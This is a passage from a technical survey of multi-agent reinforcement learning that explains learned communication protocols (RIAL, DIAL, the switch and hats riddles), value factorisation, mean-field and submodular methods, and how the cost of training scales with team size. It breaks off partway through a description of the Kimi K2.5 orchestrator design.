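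Foerster and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for n agents that lasts up to 4n − 6 days. A correct announcement earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and making none earns 0. The agents have no chance to agree on a plan, so they have to learn one.

On each day, an agent observes one of three things: it is outside the room, it is inside with the switch on, or it is inside with the switch off. By day t, it can have had any of 3ᵗ histories. The count in the paper allows four options after each history, because the agent can announce or stay silent and can set the switch to on or off. Over T days, one agent therefore has

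4^(3 + 3² + … + 3ᵀ) = 4^((3ᵀ⁺¹ − 3)/2)

deterministic policies. Four agents have ten days, so each has 4^88,572 policies, a number with 53,326 digits. The paper gives this figure as the size of the policy space for four agents, but it covers only one of them. Together they have 4^354,288 joint policies.

Without the switch, an agent would see only whether it was in the room and choose only whether to announce. By the same rule, it would have 2^2,046 policies over ten days. With the switch, it has 2^177,144 (equal to 4^88,572), so one bit of communication makes the exponent about 87 times as large.

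| Agents | Days | Policies per agent without the switch | Policies per agent with the switch | Joint policies with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2^126 | 2^2,184 | 2^6,552 |
| 4 | 10 | 2^2,046 | 2^177,144 | 2^708,576 |

The four extra days account for most of the difference between the rows. If three agents also had ten days, they would have 2^531,432 joint policies, so adding the fourth agent raises the exponent by only a third.

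These counts also greatly overstate the search a learner faces. They include choices for agents outside the room, who cannot touch the switch or announce anything. Counting only histories that end inside the room reduces the number of policies per agent from 4^88,572 to 4^59,048. Many of the remaining policies differ only in situations that rarely or never occur, and others are identical except that the meanings of "on" and "off" are swapped.

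Good protocols can also be very simple. From the third day on, one optimal strategy for three agents uses the switch to show whether one or two agents have visited. A new visitor who finds that two others have been there makes the announcement. Each agent needs to know only the day, the position of the switch and whether it has visited before. Over six days, that makes 24 situations with three options each (on, off or announce), so there are about 2.8 × 10¹¹ such rules, compared with 4^1,092 policies in the full count. A learning algorithm doesn't test even these one by one, because each update changes how the network behaves in many situations at once.

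### How agents learned the switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent treats its message as one more action and learns the message's value by deep Q-learning. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender also gets feedback during training on how its message affected the receiver. They tested each method with one network shared by all agents and with a separate network for each agent.

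With three agents, all four versions learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and did much better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with a shared network learned fastest. With four agents, it again did best, but RIAL with separate networks did not beat agents that could not communicate.

Agents that ignore the switch can still do fairly well by waiting until the last day to announce. With three agents and six days, all of them visit the room in time in 74% of episodes, so this rule earns 0.48 on average, or about 65% of what the team could earn if it always knew who had visited. With four agents and ten days, the rule earns 0.56, or about 72%. The larger task therefore offers less additional reward for finding a good protocol, and it also has many more possible protocols. Both differences could make the agents less likely to learn to communicate.

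In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried the same riddle earlier with another form of deep Q-learning. To find out when three agents began to use the switch, they also trained a team whose switch was disabled. The two teams did equally well for about 3,500 episodes. After that, only the team with a working switch continued to improve beyond the last-day rule.

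With four agents, most runs clearly beat the last-day rule and approached 90% of the highest possible score, but some were not significantly better than the rule. The agents typically used the switch to show whether two or three of them had visited, and made a false announcement about 5% of the time. In this earlier study, even teams of three could hardly learn the riddle with separate networks, although such teams succeeded in the later one. The number of agents at which learning fails thus depends heavily on the method.

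Sharing a neural network helps because it makes agents interpret messages in the same way. Suppose one robot sends a signal to k others, which must all respond correctly, and each receiver has independently settled at random on one of two languages. The probability that they all match the sender is 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for one receiver and 1/512 for nine. If the receivers share one network that treats them alike, they all use the same language, so the probability is 1/2 for any number of receivers.

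### Learning messages from gradients

In RIAL, a sender can judge a message only by the reward that follows, which also depends on whether the receiver understood it. DIAL still uses the reward, but replaces much of this trial and error with a direct calculation. During training, the message is a real number that goes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The algorithm calculates how the receiver's prediction error would change if that number were slightly higher or lower, and adjusts the sender's network to reduce the error.

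In the game with two random bits, rewards of 1 and −1 cancel out, so RIAL's sender gets no signal on average. The gradient that DIAL passes back also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the positive and negative contributions need not cancel. This works only if the receiver's network responds at least slightly to the message, which random starting weights usually ensure.

After training, agents can send only the discrete messages that the task allows, so DIAL converts positive numbers to 1 and the rest to 0. To prepare agents for this, DIAL adds random noise to the messages during training and maps them to values between 0 and 1. The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, which pushes the messages into two separate groups. Foerster and colleagues found that training did not succeed without the noise.

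DIAL also helped in tasks with only two agents. In one, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after five steps. Each agent could send one bit per step, and four of these bits arrived in time to be useful, enough for 16 different messages. DIAL with a shared network learned an optimal code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn the task.

DIAL's disadvantage is that it needs access to every agent's network during training. This is usually possible when one organisation trains a team in a simulator, but not when robots or trading programs come from different companies that keep their networks private.

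### The hats riddle with up to 20 agents

In their earlier paper, Foerster and colleagues also used a riddle in which communication worked in much larger teams. Prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or blue hat, and each sees only the hats in front of him. Starting from the back, each must name the colour of his own hat, and everyone hears the answers.

The best strategy uses the first answer as a message. The prisoner at the back says "blue" if he sees an even number of blue hats and "red" if he sees an odd number. The next prisoner counts the blue hats in front of him and works out his own colour by checking whether the count is still even or odd. Everyone after him can do the same, taking the earlier answers into account. Only the first prisoner has to guess, so on average 19.5 of the 20 prisoners answer correctly.

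Agents trained by Foerster and colleagues came close to this optimum in teams of 3 to 20. The training curriculum began with small teams and added larger ones whenever performance was nearly optimal. All agents shared a network, and in a team of n agents each explored at a rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/n), so that in half of all episodes no agent explored, whatever the team's size. In a team of ten, tabular Q-learning and the same deep learning method with a separate network for each agent both did much worse.

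Larger teams did not learn the textbook strategy. The first agent's answer matched it in every trial with three or five agents, in 80% of trials with eight, and in 51–53% with 12 or more, about the rate expected by chance. Foerster and colleagues believe that the larger teams spread the information across many agents' answers.

The scoring probably explains part of the difference from the switch riddle. In the hats riddle, the reward is the number of correct answers, so the agents can improve gradually. For example, if every other agent names the colour of the next agent's hat, and that agent repeats it, the team gets 75% of its answers right on average, and each pair that does this raises the score by itself. The agents also hear all earlier answers and speak only once. In the switch riddle, the agents have to pass on all the information in a few visits to the room, and the reward comes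 only at the end.

### When nobody listens

A communication channel can remain useless even after long training. If the speaker sends random messages, the listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then has no reason to send anything meaningful. Game theorists call this Nash equilibrium a babbling equilibrium.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* why agents often stay in this equilibrium even when a message carries a little information by chance. If the listener has a single best action without communication, it should keep choosing that action until the messages are reliable enough to make another action better.

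Suppose a speaker tells a listener which side a treasure is on, and the treasure is on the left 70% of the time. Without messages, the listener should always go left. It should follow a message of "right" only if the speaker is correct more than 70% of the time. Below that threshold, improving the speaker's accuracy doesn't increase the reward. Many training algorithms also reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards random messages.

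Eccles and colleagues added two terms to the training objective to get communication started:

- A signalling bias encourages the speaker to use all its messages about equally often overall, but to make each message depend on what it has observed.
- A listening bias encourages the listener to act differently from how it would act if it had received no messages.

The two biases are meant to make one agent use the channel consistently enough for the other to learn from it. They do not specify what a message should mean. Most policies that satisfy them do not earn a high reward, because a speaker can pass on irrelevant facts and a listener can react in unhelpful ways.

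In the first test, the speaker saw one handwritten digit and the listener saw another. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and both agents earned a reward of 1 if the listener gave the correct sum. Without communication, the listener can be right only 10% of the time. There are about 670 billion ways to assign a different one of the 20 symbols to each digit, so many perfect codes exist and the difficulty is agreeing on one.

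The second test, Treasure Hunt, took place in four tunnels. One agent could easily find the treasure but could not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for a long time unless it got help. Each agent could send one of five symbols at each step. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with each combination of biases and counted the runs that ended with useful communication.

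| Added bias | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

"Useful" here means an average reward above 0.2 for the digit sums. For Treasure Hunt, it means a reward above 13, the most that any of 50 runs without communication achieved. The agents trained independently, without passing gradients through their messages, so a protocol can start to form without DIAL.

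The biases did not ensure that the agents found the best protocol. In Treasure Hunt, the speaker often reported on only one tunnel, which left the listener to search the other three. Both tests had only two agents, so they show that babbling can prevent communication in the smallest possible team, but not whether the biases work as well in larger teams.

### Finding where a channel works

Most experiments give agents a channel that works everywhere, but a real radio may have no signal behind a wall, and satellites that communicate by laser need a clear line of sight. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that first have to find out where they can communicate. "Cheap talk" is communication that affects the reward only through what the receiver does.

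The paper's main task places two agents in separate rooms. The receiver has to leave through one of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. The correct exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −0.5. Messages arrive only while both agents stand in working phone booths, and walking to a booth gives no reward. Communication therefore improves the reward only once both agents have reached the booths and agreed on a language, and the receiver has used the correct exit.

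Five existing methods, including QMIX and independent Q-learning, never found the working booth. Their receivers ended up choosing an exit at random, which earns 0.25 on average. Even a perfect method for learning a language would not have helped, because the agents never had a chance to use it.

Lo and colleagues added a reward for reaching places where the sender's actions change what the receiver observes. Their algorithm measures this effect by trying the sender's possible actions in a simulator. The sender then quickly learned the shortest route to the booth. In a second stage, the agents learned to use the booth through DIAL, and their reward rose well above 0.25. Without either the added reward or DIAL, the agents went back to guessing.

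In a maze with several working booths, the added reward also led the sender to prefer a reliable booth over a nearer one that often lost messages. But the method needs a simulator to show what would have happened after each action, and a team learning in the real world would not have one.

### Free communication makes planning easier

The strongest argument that communication reduces the difficulty comes from complexity theory. If agents can send messages without penalty, and the messages arrive instantly and reliably and every agent understands them, the team can share all its observations at every step and act as a single decision-maker.

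Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that when sending messages carries no penalty, a team can do no better than to have its members share everything they observe. Suppose a team achieves some reward with another protocol, which might involve silence or even lies. If its members share everything instead, each can work out which messages the other protocol would have produced and act on those, so the team earns at least the same reward.

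With full sharing, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. The table shows how this changes the difficulty of planning for a fixed number of steps in a known environment.

| What the agents' combined observations reveal | No messages | Messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
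| Part of the state | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

NEXP-complete problems are extremely hard, as hard as Dec-POMDPs in general. A PSPACE-complete problem needs memory that grows only polynomially with its size, but it may still take exponential time. An algorithm can solve a P-complete problem in polynomial time. If every agent already sees the whole state, planning is P-complete with or without messages, because the agents have nothing to tell each other.

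However, "polynomial" again means polynomial in the number of joint states and joint actions, both of which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the proof, the single decision-maker still chooses from all the joint actions. Pynadath and Tambe note that an amount of computation polynomial in the number of states may be impractically large.

Agents that share observations still have to explore. In the combination lock, they observe only the shared reward, so sharing observations does not help them find the right combination. The results apply to a team that knows its environment and already has a language, while the agents in the experiments on learned protocols had to learn both, so the two sets of findings do not contradict each other.

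### Deciding what to share

The advantage of communication depends on agents being able to send messages without penalty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that when every message carries a penalty, finding the best communication policy is as hard as solving the original problem without communication, even though the agents learn the full state whenever they exchange information.

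Deciding what to say can still be easy. For a class of teams with a constant penalty per message, the paper proves that some optimal policy sends only the agent's latest observation or nothing. The agent also has to decide when the information is worth the penalty, which is the harder problem.

In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) looked for conditions that make this decision manageable. In their model, all agents receive some information automatically and choose at each step what else to share. Each choice can carry a penalty, and whatever an agent shares goes to all the others.

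Liu and colleagues proved that the problem remains PSPACE-hard in general if one agent can influence another who doesn't know what the first agent knew. Even without this complication, it is NP-hard if agents may use their private information to decide whether to share, since a teammate can then draw conclusions from silence. They therefore let agents base this decision only on what everyone already knows, although agents can still share private information.

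With this restriction and several others, including that the team's combined observations must be informative enough to tell different situations apart, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal strategy using quasi-polynomial time and samples. A quasi-polynomial bound resembles a polynomial one, but its exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives a bound of this kind for agents that share information according to fixed rules:

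(A O)^(C log(S H O / (γ ε)) / γ⁴) × log(1/δ)

S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the number of steps, ε is the accuracy, δ is the probability of failure and C is a constant. The parameter γ measures how informative the observations are. The exponent contains the fourth power of 1/γ, so halving γ makes the exponent at least 16 times as large.

Such a bound can still grow quickly with the number of agents, because Liu and colleagues measure the size of a problem by its joint actions and joint observations, which grow exponentially. If the number of joint states also grows exponentially, its logarithm adds a factor of n to the exponent. For the warehouse, a bound of this form would therefore grow faster than exponentially with the number of robots, although training might actually need far fewer resources.

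Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on two small standard problems, with 20 random seeds each. Even the agents in the "no sharing" condition received all information after a one-step delay. The table shows the reward minus the communication penalty for ten-step episodes.

| Problem | No extra sharing | Sharing at 0.1 per item | Sharing at 0.01 per item | Free sharing of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
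| Tiger behind a door | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Moving on a 3 by 3 grid | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In the tiger problem, agents did better when the penalty for communicating was smaller, as expected. On the grid, agents that chose what to share under a small penalty also did better than agents that shared nothing extra. Agents that shared everything without a penalty did worst in episodes of eight steps, but they did better than agents that shared nothing extra in episodes of four and six steps.

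More information cannot lower the best possible reward, since agents can always ignore it. The poor result must therefore come from the learning algorithm or its approximations. One plausible explanation is that a policy that uses more information is harder to learn, particularly over longer episodes.

### Message traffic

Communication also takes up bandwidth and computing time. If every agent sends its own message to every other agent, n agents need n(n − 1) directed links, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples the traffic.

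| Arrangement | Links | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other | n(n − 1) | 90 | 9,900 |
| Every agent to three neighbours | 3n | 30 | 300 |
| To and from a central coordinator | 2n | 20 | 200 |

With a broadcast channel such as radio, n transmissions can reach everyone, but each agent still has to process n − 1 messages.

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes many ways to reduce message traffic. Early methods, including RIAL and DIAL, connected all agents and were tested on small teams. Later methods often let agents send messages only to nearby teammates or route all messages through a coordinator. Some let each agent decide whether to send a message, while others select a limited number of senders at each step. One method blocks messages that are too similar to recent ones.

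Restricting communication can make learning easier by leaving each agent fewer messages to interpret, but an agent that learns when to speak has another decision to explore. A fixed rule, such as communicating only with the three nearest neighbours, avoids that extra decision but fails if the important information comes from further away.

The difficulty also depends on how agents combine messages. If they place all messages side by side, the input to each network grows linearly with the size of the team. CommNet, another early method, averages the messages instead, so its input stays the same length. But averaging gives every sender equal weight, so it can obscure one teammate's urgent warning. Later methods learn how much weight to give each message.

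### Languages known in advance

Agents don't have to invent a language if their designers choose one for them. Warehouse robots, for example, could broadcast their coordinates and destinations in a fixed format. They would still have to learn how to act on this information, but they could not settle on incompatible meanings. Foerster and colleagues note that most research before 2016 used such predefined protocols. Agents built on language models also start with a common language.

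A fixed format also removes the babbling problem, because the messages are informative from the first episode. The listener then learns from messages as it does from its own sensors. But the designer has to know in advance what will be worth sending. For example, a robot that can report only its position cannot warn others about a spill on the floor.

### Messages between agents and data between training machines

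Researchers also use "communication" for the exchange of training data, which is separate from the messages agents send each other. A message in the switch riddle affects what an agent does next, so the agents need a common language. Training machines exchange records of observations, actions and rewards to update the policies. These records have a fixed format, so the agents have nothing to decode, and they might not exchange any messages while they act.

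In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, Xiong and Singh (2026) model agents that can read a shared store of team rewards and other agents' actions only during communication rounds. Between rounds, the agents must update their policies from old data. As with experience replay, importance sampling becomes unreliable when the data is too outdated.

The algorithm predicts how the policies will change and collects data for the predicted policies in advance, so the agents can make several updates before they need another round. In potential games, which include games with a shared reward, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of rounds grows like 1/ε^(3/4) and the number of samples like 1/ε^(11/4). Ignoring all other factors, an accuracy of ε = 0.01 would take about 32 rounds and 316,000 samples. The number of samples depends on the largest number of actions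 available to any one agent, not on the number of joint actions.

Xiong and Singh also added policy prediction to MAPPO and found that the modified version still performed well with much less frequent data exchange, while the standard version failed. Policy prediction reduces network traffic during training, but it does not help agents that need to tell each other what they see.

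## When adding agents does not multiply the cost

The exponential counts so far describe tasks in which the outcome of one joint action may be unrelated to the outcome of any other. The main objection is that few real tasks are like this. A warehouse robot's move usually affects only the robots near it, many robots are interchangeable, and what works in one corner tends to work in another. Algorithms that use these patterns can avoid much of the exponential growth, but each relies on assumptions that some tasks violate.

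### Team values built from individual values

A central Q-learner for ten warehouse robots has to find the largest of 9,765,625 values whenever it updates an estimate or chooses the best joint action. Value factorisation avoids this search by building the team's value from one value per agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up:

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

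Each term depends on one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every agent picks its own best action. Ten robots with five actions each compare only 50 values in total, and no robot needs to know what the others choose.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a sum is more restrictive than necessary. Its method, QMIX, feeds the agents' individual values into a mixing network whose output, the team's value, never falls when an input rises. If the agents start from any joint action and switch one at a time to the actions they value most, no switch lowers the team's value. The final joint action is therefore at least as good as any other, so n small searches again find the maximum over all Aⁿ joint actions.

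QMIX guarantees this property by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate small networks generate these weights from the full state (*QMIX*, 2018). The state can therefore affect the team's value in any way, but an increase in one agent's individual value can never lower the team's value.

The climbing game breaks the rule that QMIX depends on, because no single ranking of the row agent's actions holds for every action its partner might play. If the partner plays action 1, the row agent's action 1 yields 11 and its action 2 yields −30, so action 1 needs the higher individual value. If the partner plays action 2, the row agent's action 1 yields −30 and its action 2 yields 7, so action 2 needs the higher value.

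The best a factorised value can do is to approximate the rewards. If training gives all nine pairs of actions equal weight and minimises the squared error, the approximations look like this:

| Pair of actions | Actual reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic function (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 11 | −9.22 | 4.25 |
| Both play 2 | 7 | −9.89 | −17.67 |
| Both play 3 | 5 | 8.78 | 5 |

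Both methods would choose action 3 for each agent. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the form of the function.

The possible loss also grows with the number of agents. Mahajan and colleagues derived a bound for a family of games that includes their example with payoffs of 10.4, 10 and 0. With two agents and three actions each, QMIX can miss the best joint action even if it earns 15 and the alternatives earn at most 10. With ten agents, it can miss one that earns about 33. These figures assume that the agents try all joint actions equally often.

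One response is to drop the monotonic restriction. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, let the mixing network take any form, so it can represent the climbing game exactly. But the agents may then miss the best joint action when each picks the action it values most. If agents explore uniformly at random, nothing in training favours solutions that avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues argue that if agents instead mostly choose the actions they currently value most, solutions with the problem are unstable and learning moves away from them. In their experiments on matrix games, the unrestricted version of QMIX reliably found the best joint action.

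The theorem covers games with a single state and starts from networks that already predict every payoff correctly, so it does not explain how a team finds a rare reward. One step of the argument also relies on the assumption that whenever the team's choice is not the best one, a single agent can improve it by changing its own action. That is false in the climbing game when both agents play action 2.

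Coordination graphs are another compromise. They split the team's value into a sum of terms, each covering a small group of agents. Suppose ten robots with five actions each stand in a corridor, and each affects only the next one. Nine tables of 25 entries describe the team's value. To find the best joint action, the algorithm records the first robot's best response to each of the second robot's actions, adds the resulting values to the next table, and continues along the corridor. This takes about 225 steps.

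According to Rashid and colleagues, choosing a suitable graph can require a lot of knowledge about the task, and if every robot affects every other, the search can become exponential again. Grouping agents does not always work either. In the climbing game with all-or-nothing coordination, *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found only one factorised network that ranked the coordinated action correctly, while a related network gave that action a large negative value.

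### Interchangeable agents

Suppose 100 agents each have two local states and two actions. Each agent is in one of four combinations of state and action, so the team has 4¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents in each combination matters, and there are 176,851 possible sets of counts. Mean-field methods use this reduction by training each agent to respond to the proportions of the other agents in each combination, as if it faced one average agent.

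The computation needed for training now grows polynomially with the number of agents, but the exponent can be very large. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that contains the factor n^Z, where n is the number of agents and Z is the number of combinations of local state and action. With four combinations, doubling the number of agents multiplies this factor by 16. A warehouse robot that can occupy any of 100 cells and take any of five actions has 500 combinations, so doubling the number of robots multiplies the factor by 2⁵⁰⁰. For ten such robots, Q-learning on the full joint table has a smaller bound than the mean-field method.

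Anand and colleagues reduce the cost further by learning from a sample of the agents. Their algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, applies to a team with one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents:

1. During training, the algorithm picks k of the n local agents, ignores the rest, and uses a simulator to learn values for the dispatcher and these k agents.
2. When the full team acts, the dispatcher draws a new random sample of k local agents at each step and chooses its action as if they were the whole team.
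3. Each local agent draws k − 1 others and chooses its own action in the same way.

With high probability, the return falls short of the optimum by at most

r/(1 − γ)² × √[(n − k + 1)/(2nk)] × √L + 4/√k

where r is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor and L is a logarithmic term that does not contain n. For a large team, the loss shrinks roughly like 1/√k, however many agents there are. Opinion polls work for the same reason: the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country.

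Unlike the bounds for V-learning and Q-FTRL, this result avoids exponential growth in joint states as well as joint actions. But halving the error takes a sample four times as large, which multiplies the factor k^Z by 4^Z, or 256 when there are four combinations.

The guarantee is also of little use for small samples. For a very large team with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, two states and two actions per local agent, and two actions for the dispatcher, the highest possible return is 10, and the bound on the loss falls below that only when k reaches about 1,500. Actual losses may be much smaller, and in Anand and colleagues' experiments the policies improved steadily as k grew.

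The savings depend on how the agents interact. In this model, a local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the dispatcher's state, but not on other local agents. The team's reward is the dispatcher's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards. Robots that block each other violate the first condition because a blocked robot's next state depends on the specific robot in its way, not on the average position of the others. The model allows different types of agents, but each type adds local states, so training takes more resources.

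### Agents that affect only their neighbours

Other methods assume that each agent interacts directly with only a few others. A distant agent's effect passes through the agents in between and weakens along the way, so an algorithm can ignore agents beyond a certain distance with only a small error.

If each warehouse robot had to consider only itself and two neighbours, it would face 500³, or 125 million, combinations of state and action. That is a lot for a table, but the number per robot would be the same whatever the team's size, so the total would grow linearly with the number of robots. Anand and colleagues point out that methods that limit each agent to its neighbours become intractable when the network of interactions is dense. With nine relevant neighbours, each robot would face 500¹⁰ combinations, as many as the full team of ten. Robots also change neighbours as they move, so a fixed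 network describes power grids or traffic lights better than a warehouse floor.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

Agents can also affect each other's rewards in a way that makes coordination less important. If several drones survey the same area and the team's reward is the number of different objects they see, each added drone tends to contribute less than the one before because their views overlap. Such a reward is called submodular, which means that adding an agent to a small team raises the reward by at least as much as adding the same agent to a larger team that contains the small one.

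In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) choose the drones' policies one at a time. The first drone learns the policy that would be best if it were alone. Each later drone learns the policy that adds most to what the earlier ones see. With the earlier policies fixed, each drone faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the work grows polynomially with the number of drones.

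This method earns at least half the highest possible reward, apart from a small estimation error. The reason is easiest to see in a task with one step. Suppose the drones' chosen actions earn a reward of G, and the best team's actions are then added to them one by one. Because returns diminish, the best team's action for drone i adds no more now than it would have added when drone i made its choice. Drone i preferred its own action then, so the best team's action would have added no more than drone i's action did. The drones' contributions sum to G, so the added actions are together worth at most G, and the best team earns at most 2G.

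The team can lose half the reward. Suppose the first drone can watch either of two fields with ten objects each, and the second drone can reach only the left field. The first drone has no reason to prefer the right field. If it goes left, the second drone adds nothing and the team sees ten objects instead of twenty. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even for tasks with a single step.

When the drones have to learn how the environment works, the method's regret over T episodes is at most of the order of

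S²AH³K² log T + H²KS√(AT)

without some logarithmic factors. Regret here is the total shortfall from half the optimal return. K is the number of agents, A the number of actions per agent and H the number of steps per episode. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

In this formula, S is the number of states of one agent, so for the warehouse it would be 100, not 10²⁰. S can be this small because the theorem assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, which lets the algorithm learn each agent's movements separately. Submodularity is not the reason. Drones at different altitudes might satisfy the independence assumption, but robots in a narrow aisle would not. The algorithm can also look up the reward for any set of agents' states and actions, so it never has to search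 for rewards by trial and error.

This guarantee does not cover the tasks that make joint exploration hardest, because their returns increase instead of diminishing. In the combination lock, the first nine correct dials add no reward and the tenth adds all of it. Lifting a heavy object is similar.

### Choosing actions one at a time

A central controller can avoid choosing from a huge set of joint actions by choosing for one agent at a time, as the Multi-Agent Transformer does. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025) give an example with six agents and five actions each. A controller that picks whole joint actions has 15,625 options. Their controller, called a supervisor, assigns actions to the agents in sequence, with only five options each time. The environment moves forward once all six agents have an action.

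The supervisor has to remember which actions it has already assigned, so they become part of the state. Before the first assignment there is one possible record, before the second there are five, and before the sixth there are 3,125. Each original state therefore turns into

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906

states in which the supervisor has to make a decision. With five options in each, a table would need 19,530 entries, 25% more than the 15,625 it replaced. For ten agents, it would need 12.2 million instead of 9.8 million.

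Choosing the agents' actions one at a time moves the exponential growth from the actions to the states. This is still useful for deep learning, because a network handles many states more easily than many outputs. The supervisor's network needs one extra input per agent and always has five outputs. But the supervisor makes n decisions for every environment step and receives a reward only after the last one.

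Aso-Mollar and Onaindia trained the supervisor on three kinds of grid task and tested it in 100 episodes per task. The table shows results for the smallest and largest teams.

| Task | Agents | Best reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through a corridor | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Passing through a corridor | 4 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Crossing a traffic junction | 4 | −0.34 | −1,860 |
| Crossing a traffic junction | 10 | −0.92 | −2,798 |
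| Fighting another team | 5 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Fighting another team | 7 | 0 | −15.7 |

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia emphasise that the best episodes matched the optimum, but the averages show that typical episodes were much worse. They suspect the method works best when agents can act fairly independently, since cars at the junction have to coordinate closely to avoid collisions. They did not train a controller with joint actions for comparison, so the experiments do not measure how much the sequential method saves.

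### One network for all agents

Parameter sharing reduces the experience each agent has to collect. Ten robots that share a network produce ten agent steps for every environment step, so a network that needs ten million agent steps could learn from one million environment steps, provided that a larger team does not make the task harder.

The gain is smaller when the robots' experiences resemble each other. If the samples from each pair of robots have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard formula n samples are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten robots provide the equivalent of 5.3 independent samples per step, 100 robots provide 9.2, and no number of robots can provide more than ten.

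Sharing a policy can also make agents too similar. Suppose ten robots see exactly the same thing and one of them has to go first. A shared deterministic policy sends all of them or none. If each robot goes with probability 1/10, the best choice here, exactly one goes in 39% of attempts. Giving the network each robot's index solves this, but the network then has to learn how the robots' roles differ.

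### Joint states that nobody has visited

A network can act sensibly in a new joint state if the features that matter appeared during training. Suppose a warehouse robot's best action depends only on which of the eight cells around it contain another robot. There are 256 possible patterns, whether the warehouse holds ten robots or a thousand. The joint state will almost always be new, but each robot's own pattern may have appeared many times before.

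Aso-Mollar and Onaindia cite earlier work in which networks transferred what they had learned between similar states, and they rely on this to handle their supervisor's enlarged state space. But similar inputs sometimes require different actions. For example, a robot may see a clear aisle while a traffic jam builds up just beyond its view. Crowding also changes how often each situation occurs, so a network trained with ten robots may have had little training on situations that are common with 100.

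### Starting with a small team

Training can also follow a curriculum over team size, beginning with a few agents and adding more as they improve. Foerster and colleagues used this approach for the hats riddle, where a shared network eventually worked in teams of up to 20.

Adding agents one at a time can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to open the combination lock. Suppose training starts with one dial and adds another each time the agents open the lock. If the agents on the old dials keep their settings, each new agent has to try at most five settings. Ten agents then need at most 50 tries, while a team that starts with all ten dials needs almost ten million on average.

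This works only because the smaller locks provide rewards that the full lock does not. It also requires the correct settings to stay the same when a dial is added. Learning to lift a light box from opposite ends may poorly prepare two robots for a heavy box that needs four robots at its corners. The network must also accept any number of agents, for example by using a fixed local view or averaging the information about teammates.

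A small team's solution does not always carry over to larger teams. In the hats riddle, the largest teams did not use the textbook strategy that the smallest had learned. Starting with small teams still reduces the computation needed early in training, because the simulator has fewer agents to move.

### Teams of language models

Agents built on large language models already know a great deal and can read instructions, write code and search the web before any training as a team. This makes early success much more likely, which matters because agents learn little until they receive rewards.

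In the combination lock with five settings per dial, ten agents that choose at random need almost ten million attempts on average. If pretraining lets each agent choose correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, they need an average of 2.9. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of agents, but much more slowly. For 100 agents, it would be about 38,000, compared with 5¹⁰⁰ for random choice.

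*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how researchers train such teams. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Zhang considers the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator to be Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public information on whether reinforcement learning was used to train them to coordinate.

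*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a system that trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations from its environment. The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this design:

- Credit assignment is ambiguous. A correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent did its job well, and a wrong one does not mean that they all failed.
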